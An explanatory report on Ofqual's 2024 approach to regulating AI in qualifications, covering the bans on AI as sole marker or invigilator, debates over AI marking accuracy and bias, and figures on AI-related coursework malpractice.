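# Ofqual's April 2024 paper on regulating AI in qualifications

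## What ministers asked for and how Ofqual answered

The Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual) is England's independent regulator of qualifications, exams and other assessments. On 24 April 2024 it published a short paper, *Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector* (Ofqual, 2024). The paper covers the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by the bodies that set and mark exams, and by students in their own work. The UK government had decided a year earlier to regulate AI through existing regulators, and ministers had asked for such a paper to see what those regulators were doing.

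Ofqual replaced its April 2024 paper ("the 2024 paper") on 16 July 2026, so the original GOV.UK address may now show the newer version. The Digital Education Resource Archive holds a copy of the 2024 paper captured on 2 May 2024 (Ofqual, 2024).

### Ofqual and the bodies it regulates

Ofqual permits awarding organisations, such as exam boards, to design, mark and award regulated qualifications. It does not write or mark exams itself. In the 2024 paper Ofqual counts some 240 awarding organisations, which issue about 11 million certifications a year. Only four (AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC) offer GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams at 16 and 18. The rest of the market is largely vocational and technical.

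Ofqual (2026) states in its guide for schools and colleges that it places no requirements on them directly. If Ofqual wants a school to do something about AI, it has to work through the awarding organisations, which can require schools to follow their procedures as a condition of offering a qualification.

Awarding organisations must follow the General Conditions of Recognition, Ofqual's binding rules for every regulated qualification. Under Condition D1, in *Section D*, a qualification is fit for purpose only if, as far as possible, it secures validity, reliability, comparability, manageability and the minimising of bias. Validity is the degree to which a result measures what the qualification says it measures. Reliability, as defined in *Section J*, concerns whether repeating the same assessment would give the same outcome. These requirements apply whatever technology an awarding organisation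 uses, so Ofqual's rules already applied to the use of AI before it wrote about the subject.

Ofqual can also enforce its conditions. It can formally determine that an awarding organisation has broken a condition, and can issue a rebuke (Ofqual, 2025). It can also impose fines. Its *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty* concerned how Pearson had reviewed disputed marks between 2016 and 2019. Ofqual can change the conditions too, and the 2024 paper expressly keeps that option open.

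### The white paper's five principles

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the government's policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator. They argued that risk depends on what people use a system for, and that the regulator of each field knows that field best. For example, a chatbot that handles returns for a clothes shop needs lighter rules than similar software that helps with a medical diagnosis. Ministers thought a new cross-sector body would add confusion and probably conflict with existing regulators.

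The cost of this choice is inconsistency, as DSIT acknowledged. Some regulators had little AI expertise, and some risks fell in the gaps between them. To hold the arrangement together, DSIT gave all of them the same five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the organisations behind them should keep identifying and managing the risks.
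- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, in proportion to the risk.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations should oversee their AI systems effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
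- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The principles had no legal force and created no new rights or routes to redress. DSIT expected to add a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, but said it would not do so if the voluntary approach worked.

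### The February 2024 request

The white paper went out to consultation, and some of those who replied wanted to know how regulators would turn five general principles into practice. The government published its response in February 2024. In that document, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers reported that they had written to 13 regulators, Ofqual among them, asking each to publish an update on its strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. They encouraged the regulators to include:

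- the steps they were taking in line with the white paper
- an analysis of AI-related risks in the sectors they regulate, and their actions against those risks
- an explanation of their current capability to deal with AI, compared with what they thought they needed, and how they were getting the right structures and skills
- a forward look at plans for the coming 12 months

The same four items appear in the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024), the web page that collects the answers.

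Donelan and Chalk (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and MoJ Secretaries of State*, wrote to the Legal Services Board on 1 February. In an annex, they suggested that the regulator explain its enabling legislation, give concrete examples of how it was applying the principles, summarise its guidance and describe its work with other regulators. They also suggested that it give the number of staff working on AI, the budget for that work and the skills it still lacked. Donelan (2024), in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, sent almost the same annex to Ofcom, the communications regulator, on the same day, which suggests a common template. Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, wrote to the competition regulator later, on 14 February.

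These requests were not binding. Ministers said the regulators were best placed to decide the form and substance of their updates. Ofqual published its paper six days before the deadline and addressed it to the Education Secretary as well as the Science Secretary.

### Five objectives and how they map onto the principles

Ofqual organised its 2024 answer around five objectives it had set after generative AI became widely available in 2023. It added an annex linking them to the white paper's principles.

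*Fairness for students* means that AI should not lead to unfair outcomes, make students' achievements worth less, or leave them unsure what counts as malpractice (a breach of assessment rules). *Maintaining validity* means identifying uses of AI that could stop a result from measuring what it should. *Protecting security* also covers malpractice, along with student data and the secrecy of question papers. *Maintaining public confidence* is largely self-explanatory, as is *enabling innovation*, which also includes efficiencies in awarding organisations' own operations.

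| Ofqual's objective | Safety, security, robustness | Transparency and explainability | Fairness | Accountability and governance | Contestability and redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness for students | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintaining validity | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting security | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Maintaining public confidence | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
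| Enabling innovation | – | – | – | – | – |

The bottom row is empty because Ofqual had no principle to map innovation to. Innovation was the purpose of the whole white paper, not one of its five principles. Accountability appears in all four of the other rows, which suits a regulator that regulates mainly by holding awarding organisations responsible for their qualifications.

The annex lists safety only once, beside security, which is harder to defend. DSIT's principle also covers robustness, meaning that a system reliably does what its makers intended. If marking software gave the same essay 12 marks on Monday and 16 on Tuesday, that lack of robustness would harm validity and fairness, but the annex doesn't list robustness under either. Ofqual gives no reasons for its matches, so it is hard to know whether it considered this and decided otherwise or read "safety" in its everyday sense.

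The 2024 paper mentions contestability twice, under fairness and validity, but describes no route for a student to appeal against a decision that AI made or influenced. Students would have to rely on the ordinary rules.

### A student disputes a mark

Suppose a student misses a grade in A level history and thinks the examiner marked one essay too harshly, giving it 14 out of 25. The steps below follow Ofqual's 2026 guide.

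The student usually cannot complain to the exam board, because most awarding organisations accept requests only from schools. The school can ask for the marked script before deciding whether to request a review of marking, for which the board may charge a fee. If the school declines to request a review, it must let the student appeal against that refusal.

The board then appoints a reviewer who has trained for the task and played no part in the original marking. The reviewer checks the original mark rather than marking the essay afresh. If a marker who applied the mark scheme properly and used academic judgement reasonably could have given 14, the mark stands, even if the reviewer would have given 16. If the reviewer finds an error, their mark replaces the original and can be lower or higher. The board must give reasons in either case.

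A school that is still unsatisfied can appeal, first to an officer at the exam board and then to a panel. At least one of the people making the final decision must have no connection with the board. After that, the school can apply to Ofqual's Exam Procedures Review Service, normally within 15 working days. Ofqual checks whether the board followed the rules and its own procedures. It does not re-mark the essay and cannot order the board to change the grade.

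These rights are weaker for other qualifications. Condition I1, in Ofqual's *Section I*, requires every awarding organisation to run an appeals process for results, with someone independent involved in the final decision. But it guarantees appeals only on the grounds that the organisation applied its procedures inconsistently or did not follow them properly and fairly. Students on many vocational courses may therefore have no guaranteed way to argue that the mark itself was wrong.

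If software had suggested the 14 and a human examiner had accepted it, the school could still use every step, because it would be challenging the result, however the board arrived at it. But Ofqual added no duty in the 2024 paper to tell a school that software had played a part, or what mark the software proposed. The reviewer would also be checking whether the mark reflected a trained marker's reasonable judgement, which is an awkward way to examine a statistical pattern that the marker accepted.

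AI could also make reviews of marking less independent. The original marker must not carry out the review, a rule Pearson (2020) admitted breaking in arrangements that affected 46,797 reviews. If the same software advised both the marker and the reviewer, the review might not be independent even though two different people had looked at the essay. Ofqual did not address this in 2024. It did not have to create a new kind of appeal, because the white paper offered no new routes to redress. But DSIT did expect regulators to clarify the existing routes, and Ofqual could have done so with a paragraph on how the normal process applies to AI.

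### What counts as AI

All of this depends on which systems count as AI. Ofqual takes its definition from the white paper, which defines AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous". Ofqual then paraphrases both terms, which changes their meaning slightly.

DSIT attributes adaptivity to training. Systems learn from data, find patterns that people often cannot easily see, and may develop "new forms of inference not directly envisioned by their human programmers". This makes their results hard to explain. Autonomy means that some systems can make decisions "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human", which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Ofqual describes adaptive tools as those that "extend beyond a purpose for which they were initially designed", and autonomous tools as those that can make decisions with no human in the process.

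The two definitions differ more on adaptivity than on autonomy. A program that had learned to mark essays from 50,000 marked examples, and did nothing else, would be adaptive on DSIT's wording because it works by patterns that nobody wrote down. On Ofqual's wording it arguably would not be, because it never goes beyond the purpose of marking essays. Ofqual cannot have meant to exclude such a program, as AI marking is one of the paper's main concerns, so its wording is best read as a loose paraphrase. Its wording on autonomy has a similar problem, because the paper discusses AI that helps human markers, where a human is involved by design. DSIT deliberately avoided a rigid legal definition and promised to watch how regulators interpreted the two terms, so some differences were to be expected. Still, an awarding organisation trying to work out whether its software counts as AI would do better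 with DSIT's version.

Ofqual's one example of a system that is not AI is computer-based marking in which human experts set the marking scheme and the software cannot go beyond it. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice paper, the experts decide that B earns a mark in question 7 and the computer awards it. This system is not adaptive under any wording of the definition. Whether it is autonomous is less clear, because no person looks at the individual answer, but the people who wrote the scheme expressly intended the outcome. Ofqual's exclusion therefore rests mostly on the lack of adaptivity.

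Ofqual's 2020 statistical model is a harder test. The pandemic had stopped exams from going ahead, so teachers sent in an estimated grade for each student and a rank order for each subject. The model predicted each school's spread of grades, largely from its past results and its students' earlier attainment. Except in small groups, the rank order then determined which student got which grade. After a public outcry in August 2020, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades, and students could rely on their teachers' estimates.

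The 2020 grading model was probably not AI, because it would have to be both adaptive and autonomous to count. People chose the formula and could write it out in full. The model drew on past data, so it slightly resembled a trained system, but it was not adaptive on either wording because it developed no new kinds of inference and did only what it was designed to do. It came much closer to being autonomous in Ofqual's sense, since teachers supplied the ranking but in most cases no person decided that a particular student should get a C. Ofqual does not mention 2020 in the paper, but it does complain that people can incorrectly conflate "sophisticated statistical modelling" with AI, and the 2020 model fits that description well.

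Separating systems that learn their own rules from those that don't is a reasonable way to classify technology, but an uncomfortable basis for regulating exams in England. Students in 2020 objected that a calculation they could not argue with had decided their results, and it made no difference to them whether the calculation had learned its own rules. The General Conditions on validity and bias also apply to awarding organisations' non-AI systems, but the extra caution that Ofqual announced in 2024 applies, by its own terms, only to AI.

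### The precautionary principle

Ofqual calls that extra caution a "precautionary principle". In effect, AI stays out of the most critical processes until evidence shows that it is safe there, while Ofqual remains open to new uses that comply with its rules. Ofqual chose to put stability first because results affect which courses and jobs people can get, employers and universities rely on them, and a mistake in a system that issues 11 million certifications a year could spread widely. It has therefore ruled out AI as the sole marker of students' work and told awarding organisations that using AI as the sole remote invigilator is unlikely to comply.

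In the white paper, DSIT wanted regulators to weigh the risks of using AI against the benefits lost by not using it. Ofqual's precautionary rule differs in emphasis because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology. The two are compatible, since DSIT left each regulator to judge its own sector and exams are a plausible place to be careful. Ofqual says it needs more information and evidence before AI could mark alone, but it doesn't say how accurate such a system would have to be, in which subjects, or compared with what. The choice of comparison matters a good deal because human examiners also disagree with one another.

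### Working with awarding organisations

Ofqual describes its way of working as co-regulatory, meaning that it studies the risks together with awarding organisations. It still makes and enforces the rules itself. It held an in-person event for representatives of more than 20 of the largest awarding organisations by volume of high-stakes qualifications. It also invited all 240 awarding organisations to a webinar, which more than 190 people attended, though this figure does not show how many organisations took part. These meetings produced a shared list of the most viable uses of AI, with their risks and opportunities.

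Ofqual launched its innovation service in late 2023 for ideas of all kinds, including AI. An awarding organisation with a well-developed idea can ask Ofqual, possibly after a trial, how it would fit with the rules before using it widely. Ofqual points out the regulatory risks. This early feedback is probably more useful than a statement of principles to a company deciding whether to spend money on a marking assistant.

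Because many awarding organisations also work elsewhere in the UK and abroad, Ofqual coordinates closely with its counterparts in Wales and Northern Ireland. It also sits on a regulators' forum on AI standards run by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

The paper ends with six things that Ofqual planned to continue:

- evaluating how awarding organisations handle AI-related malpractice, and following up incidents
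- using evidence to issue more guidance, advice or clarifications
- researching how well AI marking systems perform, including for checking human marking
- researching what students, teachers, parents and the public think about AI in assessment
- talking with awarding organisations about risks and opportunities
- bringing in AI-specific categories for awarding organisations to use when they report malpractice

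The reporting categories are the most concrete item, since without them nobody can count AI cases separately from other cheating. The marking research could eventually supply the evidence that the precautionary principle requires. None of the six items has a date, although ministers asked for a 12-month plan. Ofqual gives even less detail about its capability. It provides no number of staff working on AI, no budget and no assessment of the skills it lacks, so a reader cannot tell whether it had the people to do the listed work.

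## Whether AI may mark exams or supervise them

The 2024 paper restates two rulings Ofqual made in 2023 on awarding organisations' use of AI. In September, Ofqual wrote to every awarding organisation to confirm that using AI as a sole marker, with no human judgement in deciding a student's mark, does not comply with its rules. In December, it told them that using AI as the sole remote invigilator is "unlikely to be compliant". Remote invigilation means supervising a student who takes an assessment somewhere other than an exam room, usually through a webcam.

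Ofqual is stricter about marking than about invigilation. An awarding organisation that let software mark alone would break the rules however well the software performed. The wording on invigilation is closer to a prediction of how Ofqual would decide a case, so an awarding organisation could still try to show that its system met the conditions. That would be a considerable risk, because Ofqual has already said the attempt would probably fail.

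### Remote invigilation

Ofqual gave "similar reasons" for both rulings, but for invigilation it mentioned no rule that a human must be involved. It argued that human involvement is currently the best way to ensure that work is the student's own and to prevent and detect malpractice. Better software could invalidate this argument without any change to the rules, and Ofqual promised to review its position as research came in. In 2024 it cited no research on invigilation software and did not say how much missed cheating or how many false accusations it would tolerate.

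AI-only invigilation appears incompatible with Ofqual's requirements "for now at least", according to RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, a commentary that followed the July 2026 update. RM sells AI marking and remote invigilation, so it would gain from looser rules. Its invigilation product lets an AI agent watch the student and intervene, and has a process for calling in a person.

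That arrangement probably doesn't count as "sole" use of AI, but Ofqual did not say in 2024 whether it involves humans enough. Suppose software watches 500 students and a person looks only at the 20 it flags. If the software misses a student who is copying from a phone, no human sees that student.

### Why software may not mark alone

Ofqual made its ruling on marking on legal grounds, because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It also ruled as a precaution, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair.

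Ofqual did not name the condition behind the legal ground in 2024. It is probably Condition H1.1, which Williamson (2026) discusses in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual. The condition requires awarding organisations to separate stronger from weaker students by criteria that assessors understand, and to apply those criteria accurately and consistently whoever the assessor or student is. As Williamson summarises it, the condition does not contain the word "human". Whether it requires a human seems to depend on who can count as an assessor and what it takes to understand a criterion.

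Better evidence could remove much of the precautionary case against AI marking. If a trial showed that software marked GCSE chemistry more accurately than examiners did, with no difference between groups of students, Ofqual could no longer reasonably object that the software was inaccurate or biased in that subject. But using the software would still break Ofqual's rules. Ofqual would have to amend the condition requiring human judgement, which it has the power to do, or decide that human judgement applied before marking starts can satisfy it.

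A new reading of that kind is easier to defend for some systems than for others. If the answer to a question is "oxygen", examiners can decide beforehand whether "O2" or a misspelling earns the mark, and a simple program can apply their decisions, so the human judgement is in the rules. If developers train a model on thousands of marked answers, human judgement enters only indirectly, through the examples. If they give a general-purpose chatbot the mark scheme and ask for a mark, the only human judgement is in the mark scheme and the instructions, and nobody can guarantee that the chatbot will follow them.

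Ofqual wrote in 2024 that it needed more evidence before it could be sure that a sole AI marker was appropriate. This wording did not clearly separate the lack of evidence from the legal requirement. More evidence alone would not be enough to allow a sole AI marker while that requirement stood.

Transparency is partly a legal matter too. Under Condition H5.2, an awarding organisation must base its marking on all the admissible evidence, and Williamson points out that this would be hard to show for a system whose workings nobody can follow. The software might, for example, have marked only the first half of an essay. The awarding organisation would have to test for that itself, perhaps by changing the second half and seeing whether the mark changes.

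### What AI may still do

In 2024, Ofqual left open the possibility of using AI to complement human marking and check its quality. Its January 2026 blog post *Using AI in marking*, which accompanied the working paper, added training markers as another possible use. Software can also flag unusual answers for a person to review, or show that an examiner has become too harsh and needs retraining.

The exam board AQA planned to trial AI as a check on human marking in summer 2024, according to Tes' *Exams* (2024). It intended to use GCSE and A level data to see how closely the software's marks matched those of senior markers.

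The ruling also covers work that schools, colleges and training providers mark themselves. Gateway Qualifications passes the rule on to them in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, which covers the same kind of marking, allows AI assistance but holds assessors fully accountable for the marks they give. A college tutor who pasted a portfolio into a chatbot and recorded the mark it gave would therefore break the rule, as would an exam board that did the same.

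Between a human who marks alone and software that marks alone there are several mixed arrangements. Williamson sets out the main problems and benefits:

| Arrangement | Observations |
|---|---|
| Software marks and people check a sample | The awarding organisation has a heavy burden of proof, and experts do not agree on how much evidence is enough |
| Software marks and a person reviews every answer | This saves no effort, and the suggested mark may sway the reviewer |
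| Software and a person mark separately, and large differences trigger a review | The software cannot sway the marker, and the differences help to monitor marking |
| Software marks most answers and people mark the ones it flags | Students get marks by different methods, which may be unfair |
| Software marks some skills and a person marks others | The combined mark may reward the same merit twice |

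Separate marking fits Ofqual's position best, because the human mark stands unless another person reviews it. The status of the first two arrangements is less clear. In one passage, Williamson writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, which would rule out software that marks first while people check a sample. In the paper's summary of Ofqual's position, the ban covers only a sole marker, which matches what Ofqual told awarding organisations in 2023.

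Involving a person does not always add human judgement. Williamson cites a legal argument that AI is still the decision-maker if a person approves its output automatically. If an examiner accepts the software's mark for every essay after a few seconds, the software has in effect marked alone. People are also often worse at checking work than at doing it, especially when most of what they check is correct.

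### The January 2026 working paper

Williamson wrote the working paper to determine how Ofqual and others should judge a marking system. It draws on published research and on discussions with awarding organisations, academics and technology experts. It includes no new marking experiment and does not compare products.

The main principle is validity. Agreement with human marks is not enough to prove it, because software can reach similar marks by different means. For instance, it might reward long answers in a subject where good students write more, and students who learned this could pad their essays. The evidence also has to come from the same kind of qualification, question and student as the software will be used for, and there should be more of it when results matter more or when software has more control over them. Someone must be clearly accountable for the final mark.

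Williamson concludes that no current AI system exercises academic judgement. The paper distinguishes judgement, which involves deliberation, from "reckoning", which is closer to calculation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can mark well without understanding an answer the way an examiner does. They can also give the same answer different marks on different occasions, even with settings meant to prevent this, and their suppliers may change them without notice.

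Studies of AI marking have had mixed results. Henkel and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, found that GPT-4 could match expert human markers on short answers in reading comprehension, but recommended it only for low-stakes use. Other researchers found that automated markers could give too much credit to nonsense written in complex language. Much of this research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the far stronger models of late 2026 would mark. Unexplained marks and unannounced updates could be a problem even with a capable model.

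England's exams also pose practical problems for marking software. Most students still write by hand, so a computer would first have to read their handwriting. Exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never test them on students beforehand, so developers have no marked answers to those questions to train the software on before the exam. Automated marking is well established in the Graduate Record Examination and the TOEFL English test, but Williamson notes that it is most worthwhile where an organisation repeatedly tests the same skill in similar students.

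Williamson cites a study in which Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o to score essays without giving it any marked examples. The gap between human and AI marks varied with the writer's predicted race or ethnicity. The model was also better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score, and the researchers could not tell which features of the writing caused the problem. The study shows why an average accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether a marking system is fair, though it does not show that every such system is biased.

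Transparency is difficult because even a model's designers often cannot explain why it gave a particular mark. A chatbot can produce reasons when asked, but they may not be the actual reasons for the mark. This matters for reviews of marking, where an exam board has to give reasons for its decision.

Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, but accepts that there are principled arguments for allowing it under the right conditions and that the necessary evidence could emerge in future. Ofqual was blunter in its blog post, calling AI "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. The day before the post, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, had told MPs that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSE and A level papers, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

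### The industry's objection

The industry's main objection is that Ofqual should compare AI with human marking as it really is. The e-Assessment Association makes this argument in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, published after the July 2026 update. Human markers get tired, disagree and drift away from the standard, so the association thinks the question is whether AI, used within existing checks, can make assessment more accurate, consistent and fair, not whether AI is perfect. It does not call for removing human oversight. Its members include technology providers and awarding organisations, many of which could make or save money through AI marking.

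As evidence, the e-Assessment Association describes a project in which AI marks showed "more than 91% agreement" with moderated benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses to humans when its confidence was low. The association does not name the project, the subject or the type of question.

The agreement rate doesn't measure the size of the disagreements. Suppose the software marked 100,000 responses and agreed with the benchmark on exactly 91% of them, leaving 9,000 disagreements. The average error would be 0.09 marks per response if each disagreement were one mark, and 0.45 if each were five. If the project also counted marks close to the benchmark as agreement, more than 9,000 marks would differ from it.

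The headline rate can also hide large differences within the 100,000. The figures below are invented, but each row adds up to 9,000 disagreements:

| How the responses divide | Larger part | Smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 short answers and 20,000 essays | 800 disagreements (99% agreement) | 8,200 disagreements (59% agreement) |
| 90,000 from most students and 10,000 from one minority group | 6,500 disagreements (93% agreement) | 2,500 disagreements (75% agreement) |

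A system with the results in the top row would be excellent for short answers but probably useless for essays. With the results in the bottom row, students in the minority group would be more than three times as likely as others to get a mark that differed from the benchmark.

Some agreement is also luck. Suppose every response was worth one mark and 85% of the benchmark marks were 1. Software that gave everyone the mark would agree 85% of the time without reading a word. Researchers often use a statistic called kappa to correct for this:

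kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the software also awarded the mark 85% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of about 0.65, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The grade is what matters to a student. If each student answered 20 questions, the 100,000 responses would come from 5,000 students, with an average of 1.8 disagreements each. If the disagreements were random, only about 15% of students (0.91²⁰) would have marks that matched the benchmark on every question. Most grades might still be right, because small errors in opposite directions cancel out, but the errors would not cancel out if the software consistently undermarked a certain style of writing.

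It is also unclear whether the 91% includes the responses that went to humans. Suppose the system referred 10,000 of 100,000 responses, and these contained 4,000 of the 9,000 disagreements. Human markers could correct those, but 5,000 would remain among the other 90,000 responses. If no person had judged those 90,000, AI would have been their sole marker, and in a regulated qualification in England that would break the 2023 ruling. Referral also works only if the software can identify which responses it is likely to mark wrongly, and Williamson warns that AI systems' reported confidence is often unreliable.

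The most awkward omission, given the association's own argument, is how often trained examiners match the same benchmark. The software's 91% would be a real improvement if examiners matched it on 85% of the same responses, but if they matched it on 97%, the software would be three times as likely as they are to disagree with the benchmark.

### Human marking and Ofqual's reply

Ofqual accepts that human marking is imperfect. Williamson draws on Ofqual's earlier research to explain that an essay may have a range of legitimate marks, and that the "definitive" mark is often the most senior examiner's. Examiners find it harder to mark consistently when a question gives students more freedom, so 91% agreement might be poor for one-word answers but remarkable for 25-mark history essays. The working paper does not give a human agreement rate that could settle the comparison.

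The e-Assessment Association overstates its case when it says that assessment "has never relied on a single human judgement", listing double marking and moderation among the safeguards. Exam boards have little time and money for marking, and Williamson says that a second marker is unlikely to check a given mark unless the board selects it for quality assurance or someone queries the result. This supports the argument for AI as an additional check, since software could look at work that no second examiner sees.

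Ofqual has not directly answered the association, but it had already made most of the relevant arguments in January 2026. One was that human and software errors differ. When two examiners disagree, the cause is often their individual quirks, and a student may get the harsher one by bad luck. Software can repeat the same mistake for every student who writes in a certain way. Williamson cites research suggesting that the public tolerates random error more readily than bias, because bias undermines the purpose of exams, which is to share out opportunities fairly. Ofqual could therefore reasonably prefer human marking even if software had a slightly lower overall error rate.

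Zerilli and colleagues, whom Williamson discusses, argue that critics hold AI to a double standard by demanding explanations from it, since people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. Maclure replies that this compares a machine with an isolated individual. Examiners work within a system of training, standardisation and monitoring that exists to catch their mistakes. Maclure's reply is a good one to anyone who would replace that system with software, but it is weaker against the association, which wants to use AI within the system.

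Bauckham (2026) goes further in *Ofqual boss*, arguing that even a technically perfect marking system would fail "the trust test" if people did not understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes. Students currently expect a trained examiner to mark their exams. The argument has some merit, because a grade that nobody trusts is not worth much to the student. But it means no accuracy figure, whether 91% or 100%, could be enough on its own. Ofqual would also need evidence of what the public understands and accepts, and it has not said how much trust would be enough.

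## Students' use of AI in coursework

Awarding organisations can choose whether to use AI in marking or invigilation, but they have much less control over students, who can paste a coursework question into a chatbot at home. In the 2024 paper, Ofqual mostly asked awarding organisations and schools to manage this risk within existing assessments. By November 2026, it was planning to change some of those assessments.

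### Why coursework is more exposed than exams

Coursework, formally called non-exam assessment, is assessed work that students do outside a timetabled exam. Ofqual pointed out in 2024 that existing rules already stop students from using AI in supervised exams. Practical assessments are also fairly safe if AI cannot easily reproduce the result. For instance, a chatbot that can explain how to wire a socket still cannot wire one in front of an assessor. Coursework is at greater risk, especially when students write at length or build a portfolio of evidence unsupervised.

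Early reports suggested that awarding organisations had identified "only modest numbers" of cases, some of which led to sanctions. Ofqual gave no figure, but it warned that the numbers could rise as the technology changed and students got used to it.

### The measures in the 2024 paper

Before the 2023 exam season, Ofqual supported the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) in writing guidance for schools and colleges. JCQ is a membership body for the eight largest providers of qualifications in the UK. When Ofqual published its paper, the current version of the guidance was JCQ's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Assessments* (2024), updated that February. It covers how to run assessments securely and how to spot inappropriate use of AI. Teachers, who see the coursework first and know the students, do much of the practical work.

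Ofqual also added questions about AI to its annual Statement of Compliance, in which awarding organisations report whether they are following its rules. Ofqual asked every awarding organisation how it identified the risks, what systems it had for finding and handling AI malpractice, and what support it gave schools. Ofqual could use the answers to identify awarding organisations that had no proper process, but not to work out how many students were cheating.

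In 2024, awarding organisations began using the AI categories that Ofqual had planned for malpractice reports. They had previously reported AI cases as plagiarism, in the same category as copying from books and websites.

### Who decides whether students may use AI

Using AI is not always malpractice. In a March 2026 blog post, *Talking to students about AI in coursework*, Ofqual described generating coursework with AI "without proper disclosure" as cheating. It also said that students use AI to brainstorm, research and summarise, and that some might be about to submit coursework without a teacher having told them what was acceptable.

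A qualification can also test the use of AI directly. A design course might assess how well students work with an image generator, while an English course might assess only what they can write themselves. In the 2024 paper, Ofqual left the decision about whether to assess AI use to whoever sets the qualification's content. The Department for Education sets it for GCSEs and A levels. The Institute for Apprenticeships and Technical Education set it for many technical qualifications and apprenticeships. For qualifications that people need to practise an occupation, the authority that designates them sets the content. Where no national body sets the content, the awarding organisation decides.

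A student could be allowed to use AI in one course and lose marks for using it in the same way in another. Ofqual expected awarding organisations to explain these differences clearly to schools, colleges and training providers.

This division of responsibility also limits what Ofqual can do about coursework on its own. Bauckham told MPs in January 2026 that ministers ultimately decide content and Ofqual advises them on the consequences (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). He also said that extended writing coursework exists partly because of how the content is designed (Schools Week, *Ofqual boss signals anxiety to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*).

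### How many cases awarding organisations have found

The table combines the AI figures from Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) and Ofqual's *Malpractice in vocational and technical qualifications* (2026). Ofqual rounds case numbers.

| Qualifications | Period | AI plagiarism cases | Share of plagiarism cases | Share of all student malpractice cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE, AS and A level | Summer 2024 | 85 | 55.4% | 1.7% |
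| GCSE, AS and A level | Summer 2025 | 100 | 75.0% | 2.0% |
| Vocational and technical qualifications in school performance tables | 2024 to 2025 | 320 | 77.2% | 26.6% |
| Functional Skills (mainly English and maths) | 2024 to 2025 | 50 | 92.7% | 3.7% |
| Other general qualifications | 2024 to 2025 | 5 | 87.5% | 58.3% |

Exam boards still penalise few cases of AI plagiarism in GCSEs and A levels. About 1.38 million students received results in summer 2025, and boards penalised more than 20 times as many cases involving phones and other devices (2,225) as cases of AI plagiarism. AI cases rose slightly while other plagiarism fell from about 70 cases to about 35, so some students who would once have copied from a website may now be using a chatbot.

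The vocational figures are more worrying. Among the qualifications in performance tables, plagiarism of all kinds made up 4.8% of student malpractice cases (about 65) in 2022 to 2023, 29.7% (about 360) the following year, and 34.3% (about 410) in 2024 to 2025. AI is the most likely explanation for much of the increase, although Ofqual has no separate AI figure for the first of these years and the list of qualifications changes annually. Ofqual wrote of "modest numbers" during the year in which the number of plagiarism cases in this group rose more than fivefold.

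### Why the true number is probably higher

Ofqual counts only cases in which an awarding organisation imposed a penalty. It leaves out cases where the evidence was too weak and cases still under investigation, which numbered 95 for GCSEs and A levels when it collected the 2025 data. A case is recorded only if someone notices the AI use, the awarding organisation hears of it, and the evidence justifies a penalty. If each step succeeded half the time, 100 recorded cases would represent 800 real ones. The true rates are unknown, and the share of AI use that anyone notices could be far below half.

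One test suggests that people are bad at noticing AI writing. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments, put eight ChatGPT essays into an assessment of 50,000 eight-year-olds, according to Schools Week's *AI cheating*. The teachers could win prizes for spotting them, but were more likely to flag human writing as AI. They gave one of the ChatGPT essays the highest marks. Eight essays is a very small sample, and the teachers did not know the children. But the test was done in the early days of ChatGPT, and today's models write much better.

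A teacher who knows the student has a better chance of spotting AI use. In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), an article for Schools Week, Bauckham listed an uncharacteristic style, an unexpected jump in quality and unusual length as warning signs. These are most useful when a student turns to AI once, late in the course. If a student has used it for every essay since September, there is no obvious change of style. A student whose work has improved through effort may also look suspicious. Bauckham acknowledged that teachers face extra work, as well as the ethical burden of deciding when to refer coursework to the exam board.

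The same older Schools Week article cites a poll in which two-thirds of 500 secondary teachers thought they regularly received work written by AI. This suggests a much bigger problem than the official figures do, but teachers' impressions are not proof, and they may have included homework as well as coursework. The official numbers for A levels are low partly because few A levels still have extended writing coursework. In January 2026 Bauckham said he had commissioned internal work at Ofqual to find out how far the risk was materialising.

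### What "all reasonable steps" means

General Condition A8 requires awarding organisations to take all reasonable steps to prevent malpractice, and to investigate when they suspect it. On 27 April 2026 Ofqual published an advice note on how the condition applies to AI, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*.

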